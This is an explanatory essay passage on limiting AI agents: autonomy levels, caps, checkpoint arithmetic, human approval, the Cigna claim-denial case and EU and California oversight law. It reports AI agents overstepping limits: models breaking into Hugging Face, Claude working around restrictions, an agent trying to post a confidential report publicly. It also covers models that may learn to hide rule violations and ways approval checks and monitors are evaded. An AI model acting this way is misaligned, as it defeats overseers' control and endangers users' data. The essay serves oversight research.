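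Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over their first 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The figures are the company's own, but they fit the public data in one respect. Hubbard found that Waymo's reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in a quarter, despite more driving. Deaths are harder to judge. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the rule of three implies that a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse. No small trial could supply that evidence, so regulators had to let the service grow large before anyone could know.

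Waymo's caution may not explain its success, because it also had different technology and a very rich parent. It still depends on outside money. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo had raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. The comparison does show that a company can expand gradually for years and still lead its market, provided that someone will fund the expansion.

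### What restricted AI releases cost

AI companies have published much less about what limited releases cost them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Providing the free use presumably cost the company less than the list price. Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up by keeping the model from other customers between April and June.

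An outsider can't work out from later sales how many sales Anthropic lost because of the safety restriction. Fable 5 cost 60% less per token (the small unit of text AI companies charge for) than Mythos Preview, so its sales don't show how many people would have paid Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it could serve everyone. If it couldn't have served many more customers in April, it lost few sales because of the restriction. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", so the restriction may even have attracted business.

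Users also lost something, though the loss is easy to exaggerate. During the suspension of nearly three weeks, they could still use Anthropic's next-best model. At launch, the classifiers sent fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model, but they affected some kinds of work much more than others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. On a broader test of practical tasks, its overall pass rate was 22.0%, close to the 22.8% it achieved on the tasks it answered itself. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It acknowledged that this had "real costs" with customers but gave no figures.

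Biologists probably lost the most from the restriction. Anthropic's own protein designers found that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster. In August, the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The restriction could delay medicines, but nobody can yet identify one that it has delayed.

The benefits are just as hard to count, because prevented attacks leave no record. But a company could measure some of the costs of each additional week of restricted access by admitting similar customers in random order, a few weeks apart, and comparing what they spend, what they accomplish and how many leave for a rival.

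## Limits on how much AI agents may do alone

A limit on what an AI system may do alone can stay in place after everyone has access to the system, when a staged rollout no longer protects people. These autonomy caps matter most for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them act on the world, for example by running code, sending messages or making purchases.

### Five roles for the person

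Anyone who caps AI agents' autonomy needs a way to describe how much an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has a lot.

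Their five levels describe what the person still does. To show how the levels differ, they imagine asking the same agent at each level for the same report on the economic impact of generative AI in the US.

| Level | Person's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes documents |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the work, and the person can edit the plan or take over any task |
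| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice, and the person can pause it or request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it meets an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the person can only read its activity logs or switch it off |

Engineers have used graded scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. The framework adopts the five roles to classify agents that organizations build for themselves, and it sets stricter controls at higher levels.

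An agent's risk doesn't depend only on its autonomy level. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple click to go ahead.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. The developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The body would then run private tests and, if the agent passed, issue a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read.

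A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. A developer that adds a tool for editing databases, for example, has to apply again, though small changes might get a quicker review. Renewal could cause serious delays, because outside reviews can take months and a developer can change an agent's tools many times in that time.

To work out an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reached the pass mark on all of them, they would rate it level 5. Otherwise, they would repeat the tasks with a person on standby, who would give more help in each round until the agent passed.

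This test measures how much help an agent needs, but a cap depends on what the agent can't do without permission. A weak agent that fails alone and passes with help would get a low rating even if nothing stopped its owner from running it alone. Testers would also have to give the agent a reason to skip a required approval and see whether it could.

### What a cap can limit

Developers and their customers can cap several things:

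- A limit on run length makes the agent stop and report after a fixed time or number of steps.
- A spending limit covers the money the agent may pay out and the computing power it may use.
- Permissions determine which files, accounts, websites and tools the agent can reach.
- A limit on the number of agents restricts how much work one agent can hand to others.
- A rule on irreversible actions requires approval before the agent does something nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

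A single limit may achieve little. For example, an agent with a 30-minute limit that starts 20 copies of itself can do ten hours of work before anyone looks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats delegation as a separate, higher privilege. On its scale, an A2 agent acts only after approval, and an A3 agent acts alone within set bounds. Only an A4 agent may pass part of its authority to subordinates.

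A time limit also allows more work as models get faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its agents, mentions a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast as usual, so an agent in that mode can do up to 2.5 times as much in 30 minutes. In the toy example from the first section, a time limit fixes the review interval T but lets the speed v rise. A limit on steps or total spending comes closer to limiting the product vT, which determines the loss.

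### The argument against full autonomy

Some researchers want a limit on agents' autonomy that no developer may remove. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research and concluded that the more control users give up, the more risks people face. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

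Their definition fits the problem of incomplete objectives well. Designers who have listed everything an agent can do have some chance of foreseeing how it might pursue a bad goal, but an agent that can write new tools for itself may find ways to reach the goal that nobody considered when setting it.

Other definitions are stricter. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale whose top level is a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. The survey finds that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. But by Mitchell's definition, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were arguably fully autonomous.

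Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. An agent might work in a closed environment that keeps its actions from affecting anyone outside, or on material so complex that people who intervened would only add errors. The Hugging Face incident weakens the first exception, because those models got out of a test environment. The drawback of the second is that people who can't follow the work will also struggle to notice what the objective has left out.

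The main reply comes from Anthropic, which argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather ask whether someone can monitor the agent and step in.

Anthropic's evidence comes from Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching the agent, though it acknowledges that they may be giving it harder tasks.

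This is a good argument against compulsory approval of every step, but Mitchell and colleagues could accept it, since an agent that someone watches and can stop is still only semi-autonomous. It is also unclear how much watching achieves. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those problems bother the user, who has much less reason to interrupt an agent that does the job well but harms someone else.

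### When a checkpoint saves work

Caps on how much an agent may do alone don't always slow it down. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, and any error spoils the result. The agent then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of finishing without an error. If a reviewer looks only at the end and the agent starts again after each failure, it needs about 2.75 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.364), which means about 137 steps and nearly three reviews.

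Now suppose the agent stops for review every 10 steps and repeats only the faulty segment. Each segment has no errors 82% of the time, so it takes 1.22 attempts on average, and all five take about 61 steps and six reviews. The checkpoints save 76 steps but require about 3.4 extra reviews, so they save time if each review, including the wait for a reviewer, takes less time than about 23 steps.

The table gives the average total time in minutes if each step takes one minute.

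| Steps between reviews | Steps taken | Reviews | Total with 1-minute reviews | Total with 10-minute reviews | Total with 60-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51 | 102 | 561 | 3,112 |
| 5 | 55 | 11 | 66 | 166 | 719 |
| 10 | 61 | 6.1 | 67 | 122 | 428 |
| 25 | 83 | 3.3 | 86 | 116 | 282 |
| 50 | 137 | 2.7 | 140 | 165 | 302 |

When each review takes a minute, checking every 5 or 10 steps cuts the total time by more than half. When each review takes an hour, an agent that stops every 10 steps needs about seven hours, six of them spent on reviews. A single check in the middle is still slightly faster than none, but once a review takes more than about 96 minutes, even that check adds more time than it saves. A company with reviews this slow can drop the checkpoints or pay someone to be on call.

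The example assumes that reviewers catch every error and that repeating a segment undoes the damage, but the second assumption is often false. Even with a check every 10 steps, the agent takes about 61 steps to finish, and with a 2% chance of error at each step, it makes 1.2 errors on average. If one of them deletes a customer's records, the next check comes too late. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand, however often a company reviews the agent's other work.

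### How much autonomy agents have in practice

In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If these agents are typical, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt about one action in 125.

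The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Claude also found people involved less often in harder work, in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is true, but long tasks also offer more chances for error. Such tasks could still be reviewed at intervals, as in the checkpoint example.

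The median run of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. It did not jump when new models came out, so users were probably also becoming more willing to leave the agent alone. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, going from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

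On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when a request is vague, but it leaves the agent to decide when to involve a person, and Anthropic concedes that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tracks how much of the company's own AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions on its systems, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that agents now hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents. The concern is that AI could move from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by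 choosing the direction of research.

Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could take the same measurements, and it plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor the measurements. If it repeats them regularly, outsiders will be able to see whether oversight weakens as AI does more of the research.

### What a cap costs

Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of what a company gives up by capping its agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If those tasks averaged three hours each, a rule against unaided work would have put 138 hours of human work at risk per 100 tasks in October, compared with 69 in March.

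Most caps would sacrifice far less than that. Agents did not complete most of these tasks unaided, so somebody already has to check the results, and requiring a review at the end adds little work. The loss also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Frequent interruptions would waste much of the benefit of an agent that watches a training run overnight, but they would matter less for an agent writing serving code, which already needs a person's help about three times out of four.

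These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show the share of all research that agents could do alone. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company's recent speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. A ban on fully unaided research would therefore have left most of the speedup in place. Such a ban is easy for a company to accept, but it would slow AI development less than a waiting period before a new model may assist researchers at all.

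### Whether caps hold as models improve

Better models weaken the business case for checkpoints. If the chance of error falls from 2% to 0.2% a step, a 50-step task finishes without an error 90% of the time. Checking every 10 steps then avoids repeating only about four steps on average and requires four extra reviews, so a company that adopted checkpoints to save work would probably drop them.

The company would probably also give the better agent longer tasks. With an error rate of 0.2% per step, a 500-step task has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, so checkpoints become useful again. If a review takes as long as five steps, the spacing that minimizes working time on a long task rises from about 13 steps to about 48. This calculation leaves out harm to others. A more capable agent can do more damage in 48 steps than its predecessor could in 13, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

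Models can handle much longer tasks than they could a year ago. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Both figures are the time a person would need, and the models may finish much faster.

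Anthropic has already loosened one limit on what its agents may do alone. In February, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. By August, the company had made automatic mode the default, according to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026). The paper cites company figures in which human reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. Loosening the limit may therefore have made the product safer, because a better safeguard replaced user approval.

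Agents may also get around the limits that remain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around restrictions, and that the cases found so far had minimal effect on the outside world.

Microsoft hopes to train its models to respect limits even when that means failing a task. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) reports that the company cited recent hacking campaigns involving AI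 agents as a reason not to delay.

Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft had not used the draft in training, so nobody can yet tell whether it works.

Training a model to admit failure rather than break rules is hard if reviewers miss most violations. Suppose a model can complete a task only by breaking a rule. It gets a reward of 1 if it does so unnoticed, 0 if it admits failure, and −c if reviewers catch it, which they do with probability q. Breaking the rule gives an average reward of (1 − q) − qc, so admitting failure gives a higher reward only if c is greater than (1 − q) ÷ q. The penalty must exceed 1 if reviewers catch half of all violations, and 9 if they catch one in ten. With a penalty that large, the model may learn to hide its violations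 or to give up on tasks it could have finished properly.

A limit that other software enforces doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A payment system can refuse every transfer above $100, whatever reason the agent gives. But software has flaws, and models such as Mythos Preview are good at finding them. A developer should therefore test whether a new model can get past the old restrictions before giving it its predecessor's permissions. The developer also needs someone watching closely enough to use the off-switch in time, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

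## Human approval of consequential actions

A payment system can refuse every transfer above a fixed sum, but that limit won't catch a smaller transfer made by mistake. To catch such mistakes, organizations often rely on human sign-off, in which a named person approves an action in advance. Health insurers, public agencies, users of coding agents and armed forces choosing targets all use some version of this. Sign-off protects people only if the approver recognizes a bad action.

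### What a sign-off rule has to specify

A rule that a person must approve "important" actions leaves almost everything undecided. The table compares a vague rule with a usable one for a hypothetical AI agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Question | Vague rule | Usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions need approval? | Large payments | Any payment that takes a supplier's weekly total above $5,000, and any payment to a new bank account |
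| Who approves? | A manager | A finance officer whose pay doesn't depend on how fast payments go out |
| What does the approver see, and for how long? | The agent's summary | The invoice, the order and the supplier's history, for at least five minutes |
| What does a refusal change? | The payment stops | The payment stops, the officer records a reason, and engineers go through the reasons every week |

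Without the weekly total, an agent could split a $9,000 payment into ten of $900. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem when it built auto mode, the automated check that has replaced most approvals in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check treats a chain of commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the check evaluates what the program does.

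Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before running the check on its actions, because the agent could make persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user had already agreed. When the company left in the explanations and the results of earlier steps, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A person who reads only the agent's summary could be misled in the same way.

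The rule should also specify what happens if nobody answers. If the action goes ahead after an hour of silence, an approver who was too busy to respond has in effect approved it.

### How much work approval takes

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 consequential actions a day and a person spends three minutes reviewing each. The reviews take 100 hours a day, which is the work of 12.5 full-time reviewers. If 1% of the actions are harmful and reviewers catch half of those, they stop ten harmful actions a day, with ten hours of review for each one. At $60 an hour, approval is worthwhile if the harmful actions it stops would have cost more than $600 each on average. The harm from a deleted customer database would be well above that amount, unlike the harm from a badly worded email.

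Reviewers also block harmless actions by mistake. If they refuse 2% of the 1,980 harmless actions, they block about 40 a day, four for every harmful action they stop. The company also needs more than 12.5 reviewers in practice, because a team with no spare capacity would fall behind during busy periods and leave agents waiting.

More generally, reviewers spend m ÷ (60pq) hours per harm stopped, where m is the minutes per review, p is the share of actions that are harmful, and q is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. The table shows the result for different values of m, p and q.

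| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Harmful actions stopped | Hours per harm stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, catch half | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| Check everything, catch 14% | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 2.8 of 20 | 36 |
| Check everything after the agent becomes ten times safer | 2,000 | 3 | 100 | 1 of 2 | 100 |
| Check only the 100 riskiest actions | 100 | 15 | 25 | 12 of 20 | 2.1 |

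The last row assumes that an automatic filter selects 100 actions, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones, and that reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each action catch three quarters of the harmful ones they see. This stops more harm than checking every action, in a quarter of the time, but it depends on the filter because nobody reviews the other 1,900 actions.

As the third row shows, better agents weaken the case for requiring human approval, as they do for checkpoints, unless the remaining harms are much worse than the ones better agents now avoid.

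### Blocking an action and revising the objective

A refusal stops one action but doesn't change the agent's goal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do. But the next agent with the same instructions might try the same thing, because its goal still wouldn't include keeping the report confidential.

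Revising the objective to include an omitted concern can prevent far more harm than the refusals that prompted the revision. In the workload example, suppose 12 of the 20 harmful actions each day come from the same omission, and reviewers catch six of them. Fixing the omission prevents all 12, including the six that reviewers missed.

To use refusals to revise an agent's goal or rules, a company has to record why each reviewer said no, group the refusals by cause, make the change, and replay the old cases to see whether the agent still attempts the same actions. Anthropic did part of this. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Those steps affect only the current session. But Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, including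 some actions that employees had refused, and used them to test the check. The refusals therefore helped improve the safeguard, which is different from improving the agent's own goal.

Approvals can last longer than refusals. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A single click can then approve thousands of later actions, while a refusal usually covers one attempt. Users can also write permanent bans, but Anthropic does not report how many do.

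Developers could train the model directly on reviewers' decisions, but approval would then become another proxy for what people want, and the model could learn which harmful actions reviewers miss. It would be safer to use the actions that reviewers reject to find out what the goal omits, and to keep some of those cases out of training as a test.

### What happened when Anthropic tested its users

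In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. The company suspected that many people were approving requests without reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers are inattentive. In the workload example, perfect reviewers would approve 99% of actions, because 99% are harmless. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant a harmful action and see who stops it.

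Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

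Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The published counts also show that combining the two methods would add little to auto mode alone. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and a person would have had to read every prompt.

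These results probably understate how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better. It found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

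Auto mode allows low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing them inside the project, and sends most of the rest to a classifier. A fast first pass leans toward blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions it flags. In the tests Anthropic reported in March, the two passes wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of the 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

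Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to personally check high-stakes changes to live systems. For people who review less carefully, the approval prompts seem to have given little protection for the time they took. Business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who haven't, although they may have been more productive anyway.

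Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of the plan rejections must be about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but they show that people push back when they have something they can judge. A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which makes it easier to notice that the goal has left something out.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, used software called PXDX to compare each procedure with a list of diagnoses that justified it. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. A former Cigna doctor described signing the denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an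 average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PXDX as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment to doctors. The company used it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, always after the patient had received treatment. It said that most claims in the process were paid automatically, that PXDX denials made up less than 1% of all claims, and that most patients faced no extra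 cost.

If those figures are right, few patients suffered serious harm. But the reply leaves out how long doctors spent on each denial and how often they were wrong. Both questions apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of staff time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each, which is two months' work for more than 60 doctors. Even four minutes may be too little. Cigna's dashboards listed that time for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and doctors complained they could not do a good job in it, according to a later story by the same two outlets, which the physicians' group PNHP republished.

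Patients could appeal, and successful appeals might have shown Cigna where its list was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

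Few people persist that long, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal. Suppose one denial in ten was wrong, patients appealed correct and wrong denials at the same rate, and every justified appeal succeeded. Appeals would reveal 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials. The company would see an error rate of 0.5% when the true rate was 10%, and would have little reason to revise the list.

The true error rate is unknown. According to a congressional letter to Cigna, which ProPublica also reported, about 80% of appealed denials of advance approval were overturned. But people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, and those denials came from a different process.

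### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

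The argument runs roughly as follows. An agency wants to use a tool that makes serious mistakes. When critics object, the agency promises that an official will make the final decision, which reassures lawmakers and the public. The official has too many cases and too little information to correct the tool, so most of its mistakes go uncorrected. When one of them causes a scandal, the agency can blame the official and the vendor can say it told customers to check the results, so neither is under much pressure to fix the tool.

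Green concludes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency uses the algorithm. If the algorithm isn't good enough, the agency should fix it or drop it rather than add a person to oversee it.

Cigna's system fits this account in one important way, because a doctor's signature made an automated denial look like a medical judgment. Anthropic's experiment supports Green's doubts about reviewers, although its testers were programmers rather than officials. But the objection is weaker when the alternative to poor oversight is no oversight. Many Claude Code users would have run the agent without any checks, so even a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven prevents some harm for them. The objection also depends on officials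 making better decisions without the tool, and officials working alone make mistakes too.

### Fewer approvals and freer reviewers

Defenders of sign-off can answer that Cigna and Claude Code show what happens when people have to approve too much, too fast. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green himself describing overseers who are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Better rules could give overseers more time and fewer cases.

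The most promising change is to ask for approval less often. If people grow careless after 50 prompts, a company can limit its requests to irreversible actions, new kinds of action and whole plans. If one action in 125 is irreversible, as in Anthropic's February study, 2,000 actions a day would lead to 16 requests, which would take less than three hours to review at ten minutes each. But fewer prompts won't be enough alone, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

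A minimum time per decision would remove most of the profit from rushing. Cigna's method saved money because a denial took about a second, and it would have saved far less if each had taken five minutes. A reviewer can still leave the file open without reading it, so a minimum works best when the reviewer also has to record something that only the file contains, such as the symptom that led to the test.

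Reviewers must also be free to refuse. Those who are judged by how many cases they clear, or blamed for delays but never for harms, will tend to approve actions they are unsure about. A company can reduce this pressure by having reviewers report to a different manager from the team that runs the agent, and by letting them refuse an action when they can't tell whether it should go ahead.

A company can test any approval rule the way Anthropic tested its users, by planting harmless copies of dangerous actions among the real ones. If reviewers stop 50 out of 100 copies, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The company could set a minimum catch rate in advance for each type of action, and halt that type whenever reviewers fall below it. This would supply the evidence Green asks for and take little of the reviewers' time.

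### What the law requires and what it costs

Laws on human oversight mostly specify who must be involved and say much less about whether the involvement has to work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People who know about this bias can still be affected by it, and the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

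These duties have not yet begun. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

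For most systems, the article doesn't require anyone to approve each output. A company whose system makes 2,000 decisions a day might comply with one or two trained people who watch the system and can stop it, instead of 12.5 reviewers approving every decision, though it also has to pay for suitable controls and training. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each check takes three minutes, 200 matches a day need 20 hours of work instead of ten. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate, which could exempt some of the uses where a false match does the most damage.

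Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

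The word "solely" creates the loophole that Green describes, since an organization can try to avoid the rule by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

Companies that use an exception can limit review to cases where someone asks for it. If 5% of the people affected by 2,000 decisions a day ask, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 50 hours a day. Spending three minutes on every decision would take 100 hours and give each case a tenth of the time. But review on request protects only people who know they can ask.

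The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026.

California's SB 1120, a law on medical coverage enacted in September 2024, comes closest to specifying what a reviewer must do. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law also covers reviews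 after treatment. It would therefore apply to a system like PXDX, even if the system's owner doesn't call it AI.

Insurers must also periodically review and revise their tools, so wrong denials can lead to corrections. Denial notices to providers must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. The law sets maximum times for decisions, such as five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, but no minimum time for a reviewer to spend on one. Regulators can impose financial penalties, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to the legislative digest on CalMatters.

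California already allowed only clinicians to deny care on medical grounds, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) explains. Three insurers' associations still opposed the bill unless lawmakers removed the requirement that a clinician give final approval to decisions involving AI. The new law adds to their costs mainly through the time clinicians take to consider each patient.

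In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to its PXDX list would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing those 17,800 claims this way would cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials would save. An insurer that had to do so would probably go back to paying for the test.

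## Waiting periods and limits on the pace of new models

A person who approves an agent's payments has no say over how soon a more capable agent replaces it. Pacing slows that replacement, either with a waiting period or with a limit that stops developers from building past a measured level until they meet a condition.

| Question | Waiting period | Limit on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| What do people measure? | Days since the developer finished training | How well a model predicts text it has never seen |
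| What triggers the rule? | A new frontier model exists | The next model would cross an agreed score |
| What must happen before developers go on? | The days must pass | People must reach a milestone in understanding or monitoring AI |
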